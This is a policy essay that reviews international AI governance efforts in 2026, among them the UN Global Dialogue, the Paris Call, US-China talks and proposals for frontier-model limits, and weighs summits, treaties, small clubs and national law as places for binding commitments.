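The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Governments had agreed to hold the meeting when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement, in 2024. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use and govern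 AI, while most other groups put safety first.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of emerging agreement listed in the co-chairs' summary. First, AI holds promise for development if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks. Second, gaps in computing power, data and skills persist and need investment. Third, governments must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and particularly protect children. Fourth, no single government or company can govern AI alone, so the UN is a useful place to meet. None of the four includes a limit on frontier models or a requirement to test them.

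This is roughly to be expected from a meeting of that size, since most of the governments, like many at the later summits, have no frontier developer to restrain. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) credits the organisers with drawing more than half of the written suggestions from Asia and Africa. But it argues that the UN lacks the authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, and that the United States stayed outside or on the edge of the meeting. "On the edge" is more accurate, because a White House adviser spoke there, mainly about adoption and economic growth.

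The Dialogue's future is also less secure than that of the scientific panel that informs it. The panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The September call and the Paris Call

A smaller group of governments went much further in September. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, put their names to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), as did the president of the European Commission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

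That last idea addresses the timing problem, because states would meet when a model reached a threshold instead of on a host's conference schedule. But the leaders only asked others to explore it. A 21st country had joined by the next day, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent.

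The UN Security Council discussed AI that same week, on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for states to assess frontier models and verify compliance.

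The governments disagreed with one another more than the speakers they had invited did. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese report of the meeting, says that France's foreign minister wanted global rules under the UN, while Russia's delegate said each state should decide on controls for itself. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes the American position as a rejection of international controls and says China called for shared global governance.

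The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting that President Macron hosted. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The list stayed open, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI, one of the original ten companies. Five of these nine countries had already signed the September call.

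France had left severe risks off the agenda of its own AI summit in 2025, and in 2026 it put them back. The signatories of the Paris Call named dangerous misuse, misalignment and loss of control as the main concerns. They promised three kinds of work:

- a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and a public collection of test methods and results
- clearer responsibility for developers, including compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise
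- faster sharing of information about serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers

Developers went beyond earlier pledges in promising to build ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". This covers the period before release, which most other international texts neglect. However, the promise is only to be able to stop, while the Seoul pledge had committed companies to stop if risks stayed above their thresholds. Developers also agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that already allows some outside testing may not have to change anything.

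The Paris Call contains no deadlines and no common risk limits. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the call was too weak. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. Mistral signed, but it still had not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul, which is a reason for caution.

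The two texts illustrate how the depth of a promise depends on who makes it. The September signatories asked for mandatory testing, but most of the leading developers are in countries that did not sign. The November text, which developers did sign, only called for supporting testing where appropriate. This is a single comparison between texts with different purposes, but it fits what Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow agreements would predict.

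### One year and one measure

At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could begin with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where governments hold manufacturers to account.

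Guterres's proposal has a one-year deadline, while the Paris Call has none. A year is still a long time, since by METR's estimate the length of tasks AI can complete could grow tenfold in that period. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework, much as each new summit host takes on its predecessor's promises. The Barbados summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urged investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, which suggests that many participants had different priorities from his.

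A week later, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all on the same day, asked for strict limits, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring AI's lead over humans by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

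A numerical score meets the first requirement better than any of the texts governments signed in 2026, but it is doubtful that perplexity is the right measure. Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. He also expected it to push them towards more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Kaplan works for a competitor, but he published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. A developer that improved its model mainly through reinforcement learning could stay under a perplexity limit while the model became much better at cyberattacks.

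Amodei's proposals depend more on governments. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of the Axios report, lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. He has a point about incentives, since the largest companies can best afford audits, but a pause would hurt those companies more than smaller ones further from the frontier.

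The companies may be sincere and still be unable to act alone. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the Paris Call, which contained no shared limits, and Google had not. Any company that stopped first would fall behind the others, so they are asking governments to stop everyone at once.

### Rival venues

Governments that want to avoid a demanding commitment in one forum can put their effort into another. The United States and China have each begun to build a forum.

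China's premier proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, but no major Western democracy joined. Hajdari reports that the headquarters will be in Shanghai with staff from Chinese ministries, and that President Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. Specialists at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw few clear commitments in the organization and called it more of an optics exercise. It could still matter if developing countries come to prefer it to the UN or the summits, because China would then have a large group of governments behind its standards.

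Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026, when the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Neither Pax Silica nor the statement is a safety agreement, but Pax Silica is the only one of these venues built around something that countries would strongly want to keep. Many members want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, a concern that arose after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. If the United States made access to chips or models depend on following safety rules, it could penalise countries by withholding that access, which would put pressure on them comparable to what banks put on countries on the Financial Action Task Force's list. The current administration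 has shown no sign of wanting to do this.

The two groups overlap. Kazakhstan signed the founding agreement in Shanghai and joined Pax Silica, and its president signed the September call. Smaller states have good reason to join everything, so their signatures show little about which rules they would follow.

Talks between the United States and China are the most important of the alternatives, because only two governments have to agree. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After their September meeting in Washington, they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to Bessent,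 the presidents agreed at Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of this limits what either country may build. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. His government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted in July that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" (Asia Times, 2026), and so far he has been mostly right. Still, a working incident channel would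 be useful in an emergency, and no other body has given the two governments one.

### Four places to put the commitments

People who want serious commitments disagree about where to put them. Some would keep the summits and repair them. Velasco and colleagues want the series to concentrate on becoming a mature institution. After New Delhi, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, promised to track what governments and companies had done about the commitments from all four summits, according to its *Building Momentum*. This approach is appealing because the forum already exists. The United States, China and the developers all attend, and the Geneva summit has a date and a host that signed the Seoul ministers' statement.

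The two countries have signed the same text only when it required nothing difficult of them. Tracking promises makes people more likely to notice a broken one, which raises *p*, but *c* stays close to zero. A better-organised summit could probably recover the lost work on thresholds and publish who had done what. Both would be useful, but the summit could not make a government stop a model.

A binding treaty would create the legal duties that the summits lack. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Aneja and Gupta want enforceable red lines for well-documented harms. Supporters can point out that voluntary promises have not lasted under competition. Anthropic had the strongest published framework, yet it no longer promises to pause if rivals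 carry on. A legal duty on every developer would have removed the competitive reason for that change.

But a treaty needs the states that matter to join, and the United States and Russia have both opposed international controls. If only the September signatories ratified one, it would mostly bind countries with little frontier AI. A treaty would also be slow. The bribery convention took three and a half years from the OECD's first recommendation. Even if the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled only every seven months, it would grow 64-fold over that period. Treaties can be designed to partly address this problem. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, the parties can tighten the schedule for cutting a controlled chemical without asking every state to ratify the change. An AI treaty could give a technical body similar power over thresholds, if governments were willing to hand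 over that much control.

Others would begin with a small group of capable states. Cheating is easier to notice, and to respond to without harming bystanders, when there are few parties, as SALT II showed. The Financial Action Task Force also started small, as a G7 project, before most of the world adopted its standards.

The difficulty is choosing the members. A body led by the United States, which the heads of the three companies favoured in July, would be quick to set up but leave out China, and American developers could then argue that they must keep pace with Chinese rivals. A group of only the United States and China would leave everyone else exposed to risks they had no say in. Several participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise already worried that Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation were splitting the world into two camps. A small group would also give the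 developers more influence, since governments would depend on them for information.

The last option is national law, the only one of the four that already includes penalties. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. China requires a government review of safety and content before a company releases a model, although Hajdari notes that the rules do not cover later changes. The hold on Fable 5 showed that the American government can delay a frontier model when it chooses. A national regulator can also revise its rules without asking other countries.

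*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies publish a common scale of hazard levels within six months, modelled on US classifications of nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Each level would require safeguards against weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and a company that hid known risks would face consequences. As written, the proposal would meet the first four requirements on the list, and probably the sixth.

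It would not meet the fifth, because national law ends the race between companies in one country but does not change the race between countries. A government that fears falling behind can loosen its own rules at any time. The June executive order on frontier models expressly rules out mandatory licensing, and in September Trump had AI executives sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

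### What the existing bodies could contribute

National law looks like the best place for the limits, because national regulators can already inspect companies and punish violations. An understanding between the United States and China would make the limits easier to keep, since each government could tell its own companies that their main foreign rivals faced similar ones. Both governments are far from such an understanding, though a serious accident might bring them to it faster than any summit would.

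The non-binding bodies could still supply parts of an agreement that two rival governments would struggle to write alone. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing needs a definition of a serious incident, and the OECD has published one. China backed the OECD's AI principles through the G20 without formally adhering to them, and the G20 could adopt the incident definition too. G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, and the United Kingdom then takes over the presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during that term, and a shared definition would be a modest first step.

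The testing network could help in a similar way. If Chinese and American officials exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, they could start with what the network learned about automated judges and translated prompts in its joint exercises. China is not a member, but the results are published.

If two governments ever agreed on a limit, both contributions would make it easier for them to check that they meant the same thing by it, but neither would stop a dangerous model.
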